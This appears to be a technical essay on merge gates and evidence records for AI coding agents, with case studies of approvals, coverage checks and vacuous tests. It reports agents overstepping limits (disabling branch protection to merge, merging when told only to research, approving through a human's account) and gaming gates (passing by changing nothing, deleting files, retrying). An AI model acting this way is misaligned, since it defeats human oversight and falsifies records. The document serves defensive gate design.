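| Claim | The tests execute at least 80% of the changed lines |
| Artifact | The free-shipping pull request |
| Version | The identifier of the commit that the gate tested |
| Verifier | The gate's coverage job |
| Result | Pass |
| Time | 14:00 |

The work may close only under this condition:

close(G) ⇒ ∀q ∈ E_req, ∃e ∈ E(G): e.claim = q ∧ e.version = H(G) ∧ e.result = pass

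Here G is the project's current state, H(G) is the head commit, E_req is the list of claims that need evidence, and E(G) is the set of stored records. Every required claim needs at least one record that supports it, refers to the current head commit and has the result "pass".

A merge gate needs a somewhat stricter rule than the formula, which accepts one passing record even if a later run on the same commit failed. The gate should use the latest run and check that it finished before the merge. It should also check who the verifier was, because otherwise a record that the agent wrote about itself would count.

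Approvals at MewDesign work similarly. Each is a receipt for one action on one version in one environment, and the workflow can use it only once. Approval to release a commit for testing doesn't cover the next commit, or releasing the same commit to customers.

The workflow had to apply this rule in July 2026, when a review led to a new commit on a change the team had already tested and approved. The workflow discarded the old approval and test evidence, and an agent opened a replacement pull request. About an hour later, the reviewing agent found that the required checks still referred to an earlier state of the target branch, so it stopped instead of reusing them. This is a single episode, and Pang and colleagues don't estimate how often the workflow would miss outdated evidence.

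They also acknowledge that the head commit can change between the check and the action that follows it. For merges, sending the verified commit's identifier with the merge command solves this, because the merge then fails if someone has pushed another commit in the meantime.

MewDesign's records have another weakness. The automation writes through a person's GitHub account, so the author's name on a record doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote it.

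### Who approved the changes at one startup

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) measured how much that weakness can matter. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds loan-analysis software. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines, among other things, how a company controls changes to its product. Its engineering team of three merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, 657 of them associated with coding agents. The agents had no GitHub accounts of their own. Manji's Claude Code sessions opened, approved and merged pull requests through Manji's account, which could also change the rules that protect the main branch.

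For every merge, Manji checked what the study calls the core gate property. Someone other than the author must have approved the head commit, and the required check, named `test`, must have passed on that same commit, both before the merge. In simplified form:

```
def core_property(pr):
    approved = any(
        r.state == "APPROVED"
        and r.account != pr.author
        and r.commit == pr.head
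        for r in latest_reviews(pr, before=pr.merged_at)
    )
    runs = [c for c in check_runs("test", pr.head)
            if c.started < pr.merged_at]
    if not runs:
        return False
    last = max(runs, key=lambda c: c.started)
    checked = (last.result == "success"
               and last.finished < pr.merged_at)
    return approved and checked
```

The function uses each reviewer's latest review, so an approval that the reviewer later replaced or GitHub dismissed doesn't count. It also uses the latest run that started before the merge, so the property fails if a first run passed but a second was still running at the merge.

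The table leaves out 63 automatic updates of third-party software.

| Period and branch | Merges | Head commit approved in time | Check passed in time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule applied, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

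From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch had the evidence that the rule required. But for 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, there were also signs that an agent had worked on the change. GitHub recorded each case as a colleague approving an engineer's work.

For some of the 71 changes, a session relayed a decision that Manji had made. For others, Manji left the decision to a session that had reviewed the code. Manji didn't record which changes were which, so nobody can now tell who decided each one. Where a session decided, a model judge's approval replaced the second person that the rule was meant to guarantee.

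The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but one of the two engineers reported that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review, while the engineer checked their findings and made the decision. Manji had no session logs from the engineers' computers, so he couldn't verify this. The enforced period lasted only two weeks at one small company, so the 27% doesn't show how common such approvals are elsewhere.

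### Four false passes and seven quick merges

The four merges that lacked this property show how a pull request can be recorded as passing when the merged revision has not passed the required check. On 1 October, the team had suspended enforcement during urgent security work, leaving a merge script as the only safeguard. After a failed job was rerun, the script read each pull request's combined status, a summary of several results, instead of the required check on the head commit. It then merged the four pull requests and recorded them as passing. The required check had failed in three of them, and in the fourth no run had started before the merge.

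The failing test depended on the date and also failed on the main branch, so the four changes may have been harmless, but the record was still false. The corrected script looks up the named check on the head commit and accepts only a successful run.

The second incident involved a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each one builds on the branch of the one below. On 14 October, agents had prepared a stack of eight, and an engineer had approved them all. An agent then merged the upper seven, from the top down, in 58 seconds. Each merge added a new head commit to the pull request below. Six of the seven therefore merged with an approval for an older commit and before any check had started on the new one. The checks began 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all six pull requests passed.

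Nothing stopped the agent, because the team's protection rules covered only the main branch and the branch that feeds the live product. The agent's action didn't break the team's policy, and the defective evidence never reached the main branch. When the combined change of 1,325 lines arrived at the bottom pull request, GitHub dismissed the old approval. The engineer approved the new head commit, the check passed, and the merge happened 14 seconds later.

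Testing only the combined change is a reasonable policy for stacks, but someone who later counts the earlier approvals may think a reviewer examined every part in its final form. Teams that want evidence for each part have to protect the intermediate branches too.

Tying approvals to commits creates extra work even when nothing goes wrong. At Bashi AI, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on a quarter of the pull requests after enforcement began in late September. In 29 cases, the only new commit updated the branch from main. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took almost no effort, which suggests that such approvals add little.

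### Approvals that only people can give

The first remedy is to give each agent its own account, so that its approvals appear under its own name. This alone doesn't stop those approvals from counting. According to Manji, the GitHub permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews.

Approvals from agents therefore must not count. GitHub lets a team name code owners, the people responsible for particular files, and require their approval. If the list contains only people, agents can still comment on a change but can't supply the required approval. Only maintainers should be able to edit the list, and agents must not have access to the code owners' accounts. An agent's note that a person agreed would be another self-attested check.

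Teams should also check whether they have given an AI reviewer the right to approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that, since September 2026, administrators can let GitHub's AI reviewer submit approvals that count towards the required number. The feature is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and new commits cancel its approvals. It may be useful for low-risk documentation, but if a team requires only one approval and enables the feature for product code, that code can be merged without a person approving it.

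The approval also has to apply to the latest commit, and GitHub offers two settings for this. One dismisses approvals when the diff changes. The other leaves older approvals in place but requires someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. GitHub recommends the first for teams worried that someone might add unreviewed code to an approved pull request.

Reviewers should put conditions in a request for changes, not in an approval. Shortly after the study period, one of Bashi AI's engineers approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged without the fix.

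### Rules and checks that agents can't change

Separate accounts are of little use if an agent can suspend the rule. On 29 September, a script at Bashi AI set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. During the security work that followed, agents repeatedly switched off enforcement for administrators, merged a change and switched enforcement back on. Agents made all the protection-rule changes that Manji found in the session logs.

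By default, GitHub's branch rules don't apply to administrators. A team should turn that exemption off, keep administrator rights away from agents, and log every change to the rules with its time, author and reason, because the current settings don't show a ten-second gap in enforcement last month. Manji had to reconstruct the history from session logs and a change log because the company's GitHub plan didn't provide the audit log through its API.

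Written instructions didn't always restrain the agents at Bashi AI. In August, an agent told only to research and report merged two pull requests. The team later wrote down 45 corrections as standing rules for its agents, but 35 of them existed only as text.

The gate should also accept a check only from the service that is supposed to run it. GitHub introduced this option in December 2021. *Ensure required status checks provided by the intended app* (GitHub, 2021) states that existing required checks would continue to accept results from any app until someone changed the setting, so an older project may still have the weaker rule. Naming the service isn't enough if it also runs workflows that an agent can edit, because two jobs can have the same name. GitHub warns that duplicate names can make results ambiguous, so the required check needs a unique name and a protected workflow.

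### Testing the code that will be merged

A check on the right head commit can still miss a fault that appears only when two changes are combined. Suppose one agent changes the shop's function from `shipping(total)` to `shipping(total, weight)`, while another adds a gift page that calls `shipping(total)`. They edit different files, so Git reports no conflict, and each pull request passes its own tests. Once both are in the main branch, the gift page crashes.

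One solution is to require every branch to include the latest version of the main branch before it merges. On a busy project, this means updating and testing each pull request again whenever another one goes in. A merge queue automates the work. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes the steps, which for the shop would be:

1. The first pull request joins the queue. GitHub creates a temporary branch with the main branch's code and this change, and the gate tests it.
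2. The second joins. GitHub creates another temporary branch with the main branch's code and both changes, and the gate tests that too.
3. The gift page fails on the second branch, so GitHub removes the second pull request and merges only the first.

If the first pull request had failed instead, GitHub would have rebuilt the second branch without it and tested again. A queue might also have prevented many of the 29 dismissals at Bashi AI that came from bringing branches up to date, because it tests the combined code without changing the pull request's own branch. The team had prepared its tests for a queue but hadn't switched one on.

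Teams that use a coverage gate should leave GitHub's "Only merge non-failing pull requests" setting on. If it is off, GitHub can merge a pull request that failed in the merge queue as long as the last one in its group passed. The combined code has passed in that case, but a change that missed its own coverage floor could be merged along with a better-tested one.

The temporary branch has a different commit identifier from the pull request, so the evidence record has to include the identifier of the commit that the gate tested in the queue. Manji's function checks only the pull request's head commit and would need an extra step here. Squash merging, which condenses a pull request into a single new commit, changes the identifier again. The gate can still compare the code using Git's tree hash, which is computed from the files alone. If the tested and merged commits have the same tree hash,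 their files are identical.

The queue can also fail. On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue caused some squash merges to undo changes merged just before them. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. The main branches contained the wrong code, though no commits were lost. The Stack's *GitHub bug messed up customer code, COO plays down incident* (2026) quotes GitHub's explanation that its monitoring covered availability, not the correctness of merges, so the company learned of the fault from customers.

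Rerunning the tests on the main branch might not have revealed the problem, because undoing a pull request can remove its tests along with its code. A better safeguard is to compare each merge's diff on the main branch with the pull request's diff. In April, that comparison would have shown one pull request deleting another's lines.

### Recomputing the evidence on a schedule

Another check should follow the gate's decision at merge time. A separate job can run a function like Manji's on GitHub's records every night, using a read-only account. Checking all 786 pull requests took around a thousand requests to GitHub. The check works whether or not the protection rules were on, so it found the merges that the rules had missed.

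The job should fetch every attempt at the required check, because GitHub returns only the latest attempt by default and a rerun can hide an earlier failure. It should also report each branch separately. In the enforced period at Bashi AI, a single figure of 267 out of 273 would not have shown that all six exceptions were in the stack rather than the main branch.

Recomputation can't recover facts that nobody recorded. For example, it can confirm that an account other than the author's approved a commit, but not that a person was using that account. Manji ran the function only once, for the study, and three days after the study period the agents were still using the same account.

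### What a signature adds

Records on a platform are useful to people who can access and trust the platform. To give evidence to a customer or an auditor, a team can use a software attestation, which SLSA's *Software attestations* defines as an authenticated statement about a piece of software. SLSA is a framework for securing how software is made. An attestation that describes where the software came from and how it was made is called provenance.

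SLSA (2025) introduced requirements for source code in a November 2025 release candidate. SLSA's *Source* describes four levels. The first requires version control, the second a reliable history with provenance for each revision, the third continuously enforced rules, and the fourth that two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent's approval can't count as one of the two required approvals. Automation can get an exemption as a "trusted robot", but only if no single person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent that follows whatever instructions its user types would probably not qualify. The approval must also cover the final revision, and approval in one context, such as a particular branch, doesn't carry over to another.

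Enforcement must also be continuous. If someone turns off a rule and a commit enters the main branch, the record of continuous enforcement restarts from a later commit. A ten-second gap like the one at Bashi AI would therefore interrupt the record.

For the test results themselves, a team can use a format from in-toto, a project that specifies how to write verifiable claims about the production of software. An in-toto attestation has an outer envelope with the signature, a statement that identifies the software by its hash, and a predicate, which holds the claim. pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for the Go programming language, lists the fields of the test-result predicate. They correspond fairly closely to MewDesign's evidence record:

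| Evidence needed | Where in-toto's test-result format holds it |
|---|---|
| Artifact and version | The hash in the statement |
| Verifier | The key that signed the envelope |
| Result | `result`, which can be passed, warned or failed |
| Settings for the run | `configuration` |
| Individual tests | Lists of passed, warned and failed tests |
| Link to the run | `url` |
| Time | No field of its own |
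| Coverage | No field of its own |

The gate can record the hash of its coverage settings under `configuration`, so that a reader can confirm they came from the main branch. Coverage and time need a separate predicate. The format also has no result for "unable to determine". A gate that reaches that verdict should issue no test result, because even "warned" would suggest that the tests had run properly.

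A valid signature shows that a key holder made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. SLSA describes source provenance as fact "from the perspective of" the platform that hosts the code, and from GitHub's perspective, Manji's account approved those 71 merges. Signing the records would have made them harder to alter, but it wouldn't have added any information about who made the decisions.

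SignPath, which signs software for other companies, acknowledges this limit in *SLSA attestations*. It tells users that they must trust its evaluation as well as its signature, and that it can't guarantee that the build system is free from manipulation.

The signing key therefore has to stay out of reach of the agent and of any job that runs the agent's code. Otherwise the agent could sign a passing result for tests that never ran. Even when the key is well protected, a signed result can still be wrong because of an honest mistake. If Bashi AI's merge script had signed its four false passes on 1 October, all four signatures would have been valid. An auditor could have found the error only by looking up the test runs, so each signed result should link to the exact run behind it.

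## Gates that pass without checking, and how to measure a gate's errors

A gate can have protected settings, measure the right commit and still pass a change that it hasn't checked. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that did this for about two weeks. The gate guarded software that searches stored sensor readings for certain conditions. It ran a set of cases with expected results and blocked the build if any result was wrong. In one recorded run, the two cases that tested for false alarms didn't run, and neither did two of the eight cases that checked for inconsistent results. The gate still passed the build after 48 seconds.

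The cause was a database that wasn't ready in the test environment. The script that should have filled it hit an error, logged a warning and carried on. The test cases that needed the database couldn't run, and the gate correctly recorded them as unavailable. The only visible sign of trouble was the short running time, which most people would take as good news.

### How missing results turn into a pass

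One of the gate's two rules counted violations. In simplified form:

```
def old_rule(results):
    completed = [r for r in results if r.outcome != UNAVAILABLE]
    violations = [r for r in completed if r.outcome == VIOLATION]
    if len(violations) == 0:
        return PASS
    return FAIL
```

The first step discards every case that didn't run. If none ran, `completed` and `violations` are both empty, so the gate passes. The other rule checked whether all the completed cases were consistent. With no completed cases, it returned a value meaning "no answer", and the gate passed because it failed the build only on "false".

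The repaired rule also needs to know which cases should have run:

```
def new_rule(expected, results):
    if any(r.outcome == VIOLATION for r in results):
        return FAIL
    completed = {r.name for r in results if r.outcome != UNAVAILABLE}
    if not expected or completed != expected:
        return UNABLE
    return PASS
```

UNABLE stops the build, as it does in the verdict function for merge gates. Jeon's gate compares the number of completed cases with the number expected. The version above compares the cases' names, so a case that ran twice can't make up for one that didn't run.

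The gate calculates the expected number from the case definitions, because a number typed in by hand would be wrong as soon as the team added a case. A merge gate should take these definitions from the main branch. Otherwise, an agent could lower the expected number by deleting one. Jeon set the strict rule to turn on automatically on the build server but left it off on developers' own computers, where some of the databases may be missing for good reasons.

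The next build ran the same six of eight cases that had passed for two weeks, and this time it failed. It passed again only after the team fixed the environment and every expected case ran. Jeon wrote eleven tests for the repaired rule, six of which failed on the old code. Jeon advises testing every such rule with an input in which nothing runs, because inputs that produce results never reveal this fault.

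The repair did not improve the cases. If a detector ran but missed the condition it was supposed to find, the gate still passed. A full count shows only that the checks ran, much as coverage shows only that the tests ran the code. In separate work, Jeon found a detector that cleared its threshold by only 0.000177 percentage points.

Jeon's system is private, so outsiders can't inspect it. Jeon collected eight more cases in which someone mistook a description of a system for its actual state, but kept no record of how many systems showed no such problem, so we can't tell from these cases how common such failures are.

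### Checks that an empty file can pass

A vacuous check passes when the thing it should examine is missing or empty. Bhardwaj and colleagues define this formally for a gate that checks whether a condition P holds for the files an agent may edit. The gate is vacuous if P(∅) is true, where ∅ is the state in which those files are missing or empty.

A gate is unsound if its check P is true for the empty state ∅. The agent can delete the files, and write restrictions don't prevent this because the agent is allowed to edit them. The state is then ∅, so the gate passes on the first attempt even though the agent has done none of the task.

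One of their own gates had this fault. The task was to repair a set of accounts, and the gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both checks, because its debits and credits are both zero and it has no uncategorised transactions. The instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for that. It now fails if any of the original transactions is missing. This also catches an agent that deletes only the rows that are hard to fix, which a check for an empty ledger would miss.

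Reading the gate's code line by line doesn't reveal the problem, since both conditions are correct. The trouble is that a statement about every item in a list is true when the list has no items. A coverage check can have the same fault in two forms:

```
for line in changed_lines:
    assert line in executed_lines
```

```
missed = [n for n in changed_lines if n not in executed_lines]
assert missed == []
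```

Both pass if `changed_lines` is empty. The second is harder to spot because its assertion always runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues searched their own 2,811 test functions for vacuous tests and eventually found 14, though the first version of their search tool recognised only the first form. Three of the 14 were security tests that still passed after the researchers removed everything the tests were supposed to examine.

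Sometimes the gate itself creates the empty list. Another of their gates, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from a file of known law reports, so it missed citations to any other series. It found nothing to check in a document with an invented case and passed the document. A coverage gate would fail similarly if it took its list of files from the coverage report instead of the diff, because it would never check a changed file that the report had left out.

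Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defects in the gates of a catalogue of 69 agent tasks, although all the gates had passed review and were already in use. They attribute every defect to vacuity, but that description fits some better than others. In 20 cases, a gate accepted defective work, and in another 14, it still did so after a partial repair. In 11, a gate reported that it couldn't run when it should have rejected a file. In the remaining two, a gate rejected sound work.

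### Empty coverage reports and skipped jobs

Common coverage tools can also turn missing data into a pass. In Debian's copy of diff-cover's *report_generator.py*, the function that calculates changed-line coverage returns 100 if no changed line appears in the coverage report.

This can happen when the report and the diff use different file paths, such as `src/shop.py` and `shop.py`. The earlier 200-line change would then score 100% instead of 30% and pass the 80% floor. The output also gives the number of changed lines and the number with coverage data, which here is zero. A gate can't require these two numbers to be equal, because comments and blank lines have no coverage data. But it can independently find the executable lines in each changed source file and return UNABLE if the report omits any of them.

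The whole report may also be missing. According to Codecov's *Commit status*, the service's check passes by default if the head commit has no coverage report. This is convenient when a team doesn't plan to upload coverage for a change, but a merge gate should use the other setting, which makes the check fail.

The Java build tool Gradle has a similar gap. In the Gradle forum thread *Make jacoco test coverage verification fail if there is no test*, Carsten explains that the JaCoCo coverage check runs only if the tests have produced a data file. A project without tests produces no file, so Gradle skips the check. Gradle could therefore reject a project with 70% coverage for missing an 80% minimum but let through a project with no tests. Carsten's workaround is to add a step that stops the build when the file is missing.

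The platform that decides on the merge can add a further gap. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* distinguishes three situations:

| What GitHub skips | Reason | Effect on a required check |
|---|---|---|
| A single job | A condition in the workflow isn't met | The job reports success |
| A single job | A job it depends on has failed | The skipped job may not block the merge |
| The whole workflow | A filter on files, branches or the commit message excludes the change | The check stays pending and blocks the merge |

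The second row is the most dangerous for a coverage gate. Suppose the online shop requires only its coverage job, which runs only if the test job succeeds. An agent's change breaks a test, so the test job fails and GitHub skips the coverage job. GitHub may then allow the pull request to merge without a coverage check, even though a test failed.

GitHub recommends the setting `always()`, which makes a job run even if an earlier one has failed. The job then has to examine the earlier results itself:

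```
def final_job(expected_jobs, results):
    if not expected_jobs:
        return "failure"
    for job in expected_jobs:
        if results.get(job) != "success":
            return "failure"
    return "success"
```

The team makes this final job the required check. The final job looks up each job by name, unlike the Bashi AI merge script, which read a combined status. It treats a missing or skipped job as a failure.

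Other build services handle skipped jobs differently. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* explains that the company had planned to report them to GitHub as successful but decided to report nothing, partly because required checks should have to run. A team that moves its gate to another service should therefore retest how the gate treats skipped jobs.

A gate can also pass because the agent did no work and left it nothing to check. Nishio's *Zero Changes Passed Our Quality Gate* describes a case at GitAuto, whose agents write tests. GitAuto's software had identified a weak test file, which ran every line of the code but checked only that a result existed. An agent assigned to improve the file said there was nothing to improve and changed nothing. The gate checked changed files for formatting errors, type errors and failing tests, so it passed when no files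 had changed.

GitAuto now rejects an agent's first attempt to finish if the agent has made no changes. If it still has made none by the second attempt, the gate lets it finish, because the software may have been wrong about the tests. This avoids an endless loop, but it also lets an agent pass by trying twice. Sending the second attempt to a person would be safer.

Finally, a check may run properly but be unable to block anything. In Codecov's informational mode, the check passes whatever the coverage is. This can be sensible. The software library libjwt makes its Codecov checks informational because, according to its settings file, they include command-line tools that its tests largely leave uncovered. A separate command enforces the actual rule, that the library itself must have no new uncovered lines. In the list of checks, though, an informational pass can look just like a real one.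 Putting "advisory" in the check's name makes it less likely that someone will rely on it or choose it as the required check.

### Testing whether the gate can refuse

A team can look for such gaps by applying mutation testing to the gate instead of the product code, which means breaking parts of the gate on purpose and checking whether its tests fail. Hill (2026) did this in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* with a program that verifies files of evidence. Hill disabled the program's refusals (the statements that record a reason to reject a file) one at a time and reran the tests after each change. If every test still passed, none of them depended on that refusal.

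A maintainer of the shop's gate could delete the two lines of the verdict function that return UNABLE. A test in which the held-out tests crash halfway should then fail. If no test fails, a later edit could remove this refusal without anyone noticing, so the maintainer should write a test for it.

Hill's method requires all the gate's tests to pass before the first deletion, because a test that was already failing would make every deletion look detected. The gate also has to accept a known-good input, since a gate that crashes on everything would otherwise look strict. The method can't reveal a check that nobody wrote, because there is nothing to delete.

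### Measuring both error rates

To find missing checks, a team has to run the gate on changes already known to be defective or sound. It can then calculate the false-accept rate (the share of defective changes that pass) and the false-reject rate (the share of sound changes that the gate refuses). The team needs both rates to judge the gate, because a gate that refuses everything has a false-accept rate of 0% and one that passes everything has a false-reject rate of 0%.

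The defects shouldn't come from the gate's author, who will think of the faults the gate was written to catch. Bhardwaj and colleagues used two other sources, the first of which was a program that made mechanical edits to finished work the gates had accepted. A test inspects this program's source code and fails if the program imports a gate, reads a gate's source file, treats a particular task differently or runs another program.

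The second source was five coding agents. They saw a task's purpose and the finished work, but not the gate, and had to make an edit that technically met the requirement but defeated its intent. One kept the heading of a contract clause and reversed the obligation under it. Another wrote a test that had no assertion and didn't load the code it was supposed to test.

For both sources, the label "defective" or "sound" was fixed before the gate ran, but it can still be wrong. One agent changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labeled the change defective. The two numbers are equal, so the gate was right to accept it. Someone should therefore check the labels against the requirements, preferably without seeing the gate's verdicts.

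The measurement itself can give a good result without checking every case. In an early run, 84 of the 233 mechanically edited cases ended without a verdict and dropped out of the calculation, which made the false-accept rate look perfect. An earlier fault had left 23 tasks out of the measurement. A team should therefore publish the number of cases without a verdict next to the two rates, and check that every case it prepared appears in the results.

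### Why the rate rose from zero to 23.3%

After repairing their gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 defective cases, and the gates accepted none. The true rate could still be above zero, because a gate that accepts one defect in a hundred may well reject 209 in a row. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. If the gate accepts x of n defects and p = x/n, the limits are:

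(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96 and z² is about 3.84. When p is zero, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which here is 3.84/(209 + 3.84), or 1.8%. To get an upper limit below 1%, a team would need about 380 defects with no false accepts.

The researchers then left the gates as they were and tried new kinds of defect.

| | Original defects | New kinds of defect |
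|---|---|---|
| Defective cases tested | 209 | 60 |
| False accepts | 0 | 14 |
| False-accept rate | 0% | 23.3% |
| 95% interval | 0% to 1.8% | 14.4% to 35.4% |
| Sound cases tested | 62 | 35 |
| False rejects | 0 | 0 |
| Upper limit for the false-reject rate | 5.8% | 9.9% |

The gates hadn't become worse. The researchers had used the original defects to find and repair faults in the gates, so the zero showed only that the gates had no remaining faults those defects could reveal. Most of the original defects were also very alike, as 171 of the 209 came from three mechanical edits that emptied a file, filled it with blank space or replaced its contents with filler text. The 1.8% limit is calculated as if all 209 were independent samples, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

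The new edits kept a file's structure but removed its content, leaving headings with no text or functions that did nothing. In ten of the 14 false accepts, the gate required every item in a collection to be valid, and an empty collection meets that requirement. Three others came from an incomplete repair: the researchers had earlier fixed the gate that passed a runbook with empty headings, but three gates for legal documents still accepted clauses or sections with no text. The original edits couldn't expose this because they removed the headings too. A team that finds a check that passes on empty content should look for the same fault in its other checks.

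The 23.3% is uncertain for another reason. At first the gates appeared to have accepted 21 of 67 defects, or 31%. The researchers re-examined those 21 and removed seven because the edits had left the work acceptable. For example, one rule banned fixed waiting times from tests, and an edit that emptied the tests had also removed the waiting times. The researchers describe no similar review of the 46 cases that the gates rejected. If some of those were also mislabelled, 23.3% is somewhat too low.

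Any such rate also depends on the mix of defects. Suppose the shop's maintainers test a gate that measures only coverage on 40 changes without tests, 30 whose tests have no assertions and 30 based on a misreading of the request. The gate refuses the first 40 and passes the rest, so its false-accept rate is 60%. With 80 untested changes and ten of each other kind, the rate would be 20%. Separate rates for each kind of defect are more useful because they show which defects the gate misses.

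A team can also use real defects from its own history, but only from before it had the gate. Defects that reached the main branch later had passed the gate, so a sample of them would make the gate look worse than it is.

A gate's error rates can change even if nobody edits the gate. If the shop moves its program to a new folder and the gate still examines the old one, the gate keeps passing changes without checking them. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose rerunning the same set of defects through each gate as the code around it changes. They have not yet tried this, but it would have caught the moved folder.

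### What retries do to the false-accept rate

A coding agent can usually try again after the gate refuses its work. If α is the false-accept rate for one attempt and m is the number of independent attempts, the chance that a defective change passes at least once is 1 − (1 − α)^m. At a false-accept rate of 5%, that gives:

| Attempts | Chance that a defective change passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
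| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

To keep the total false-accept rate at 5% over ten attempts, the gate would need a rate of about 0.5% per attempt. A per-attempt rate of 1.8%, the upper limit from the 209 defects, would give a total of about 17%.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely quite true. If the agent resubmits the same code to a gate without flaky tests or a model judge, it gets the same verdict every time. If the agent changes its code after each refusal, it may get better at satisfying the gate without getting better at the task, and the true figure could be above 40%. Bhardwaj and colleagues would like to measure whether the rate rises from one attempt to the next, but they don't have enough data.

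Two teams can report the same gate and the same error rate even though one allows a single attempt and the other ten, so the number of attempts should appear next to the rate. Retries do help sound changes get through. If the gate refuses 5% of these at random, a second run reduces the share to 0.25%. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent try a few times, keep every result, and then ask a person to look at the change.

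### False rejects and the pressure to bypass the gate

People who write gates seem to know less about where their gates are too strict than about where they are too lenient. Bhardwaj and colleagues had found six gate defects by hand before they built their measuring tools. The documentation already mentioned three of the four false accepts, but neither of the two false rejects. One gate rejected a valid way of marking a change that breaks older software, and the other rejected valid ways of listing a program's dependencies. Six cases are very few, but a plausible explanation is that anyone who knew a format was valid would have written the gate to allow it.

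Even with a low false-reject rate, many of a gate's refusals can be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 pull requests, the gate refused 90 of the 100 defective ones and 45 of the 900 sound ones, so a third of its refusals were wrong. If better agents reduce the number of defective pull requests to 20, the gate refuses 18 of them and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Nearly three quarters of its refusals are now wrong, although its error rates haven't changed. Developers who see this every day will look for ways to bypass the gate.

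One common way to disable a gate is to make its check advisory. In a pull request titled *chore: Set patch coverage to informational*, a team explained that fixing a one-line typo could count as 0% coverage of the change, so it made the check always pass and only display the percentage. This prevents false rejects, but the gate no longer blocks large untested changes either. Passing all one-line changes automatically would also be a mistake, because the shop's €50 fault is a one-line change. The gate can instead require a person's approval for small changes that fall below the coverage floor, which takes seconds for a typo.

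A gate can also pass untested code when its workflow runs only for changes to product code. A pull request that edits only documentation doesn't start the workflow, so it waits forever for the required check. According to Mergify's *Path filters are not a CI gate*, the usual workaround is a second job with the same name that runs for all other changes and only reports success. If the shop adds a folder for payments and nobody adds it to the list of product code, the second job reports success for every change to the payment code without running a single test. It's safer to start the same job for every pull request and have the gate check the diff to determine whether tests are needed, always running them for unfamiliar folders.

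Exceptions also let more defects through. If the gate passes 5% of defective changes and people override one in ten of its correct refusals, 14.5% of defective changes reach the main branch (5% + 95% × 10%). An exception should therefore turn off only one rule for one commit, even when a person has approved it. If most exceptions concern the same rule, the team should probably change that rule, then run its stored defects through the gate again.

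### A short audit

Hill suggests asking whether a check can pass without running, and whether anyone has shown, in this run and on this machine, that it can fail. To answer the second question, the gate can start each run by checking a stored bad change and continue only if it rejects that change.

To answer the first question, an auditor can try the following situations in a copy of the repository. The last one, a sound change, matters as much as the others because a gate that blocked every change would handle all the others correctly.

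| Situation | What the gate should do |
|---|---|
| The coverage report is missing or empty | Return UNABLE |
| The report uses different file paths from the diff | Return UNABLE |
| One of several parallel test jobs never starts | Return UNABLE |
| The test run finds no tests | Return UNABLE |
| A test fails, so the platform skips the coverage job | Block the merge |
| The agent was asked to fix something and changed nothing | Ask a person |
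| The tests run 60 of 200 changed lines, with a floor of 80% | Return FAIL |
| The pull request adds an exclusion that would raise coverage above the floor | Return FAIL, using the main branch's rules |
| The tests run every changed line, but a held-out test fails | Return FAIL |
| The change is sound and well tested | Return PASS |
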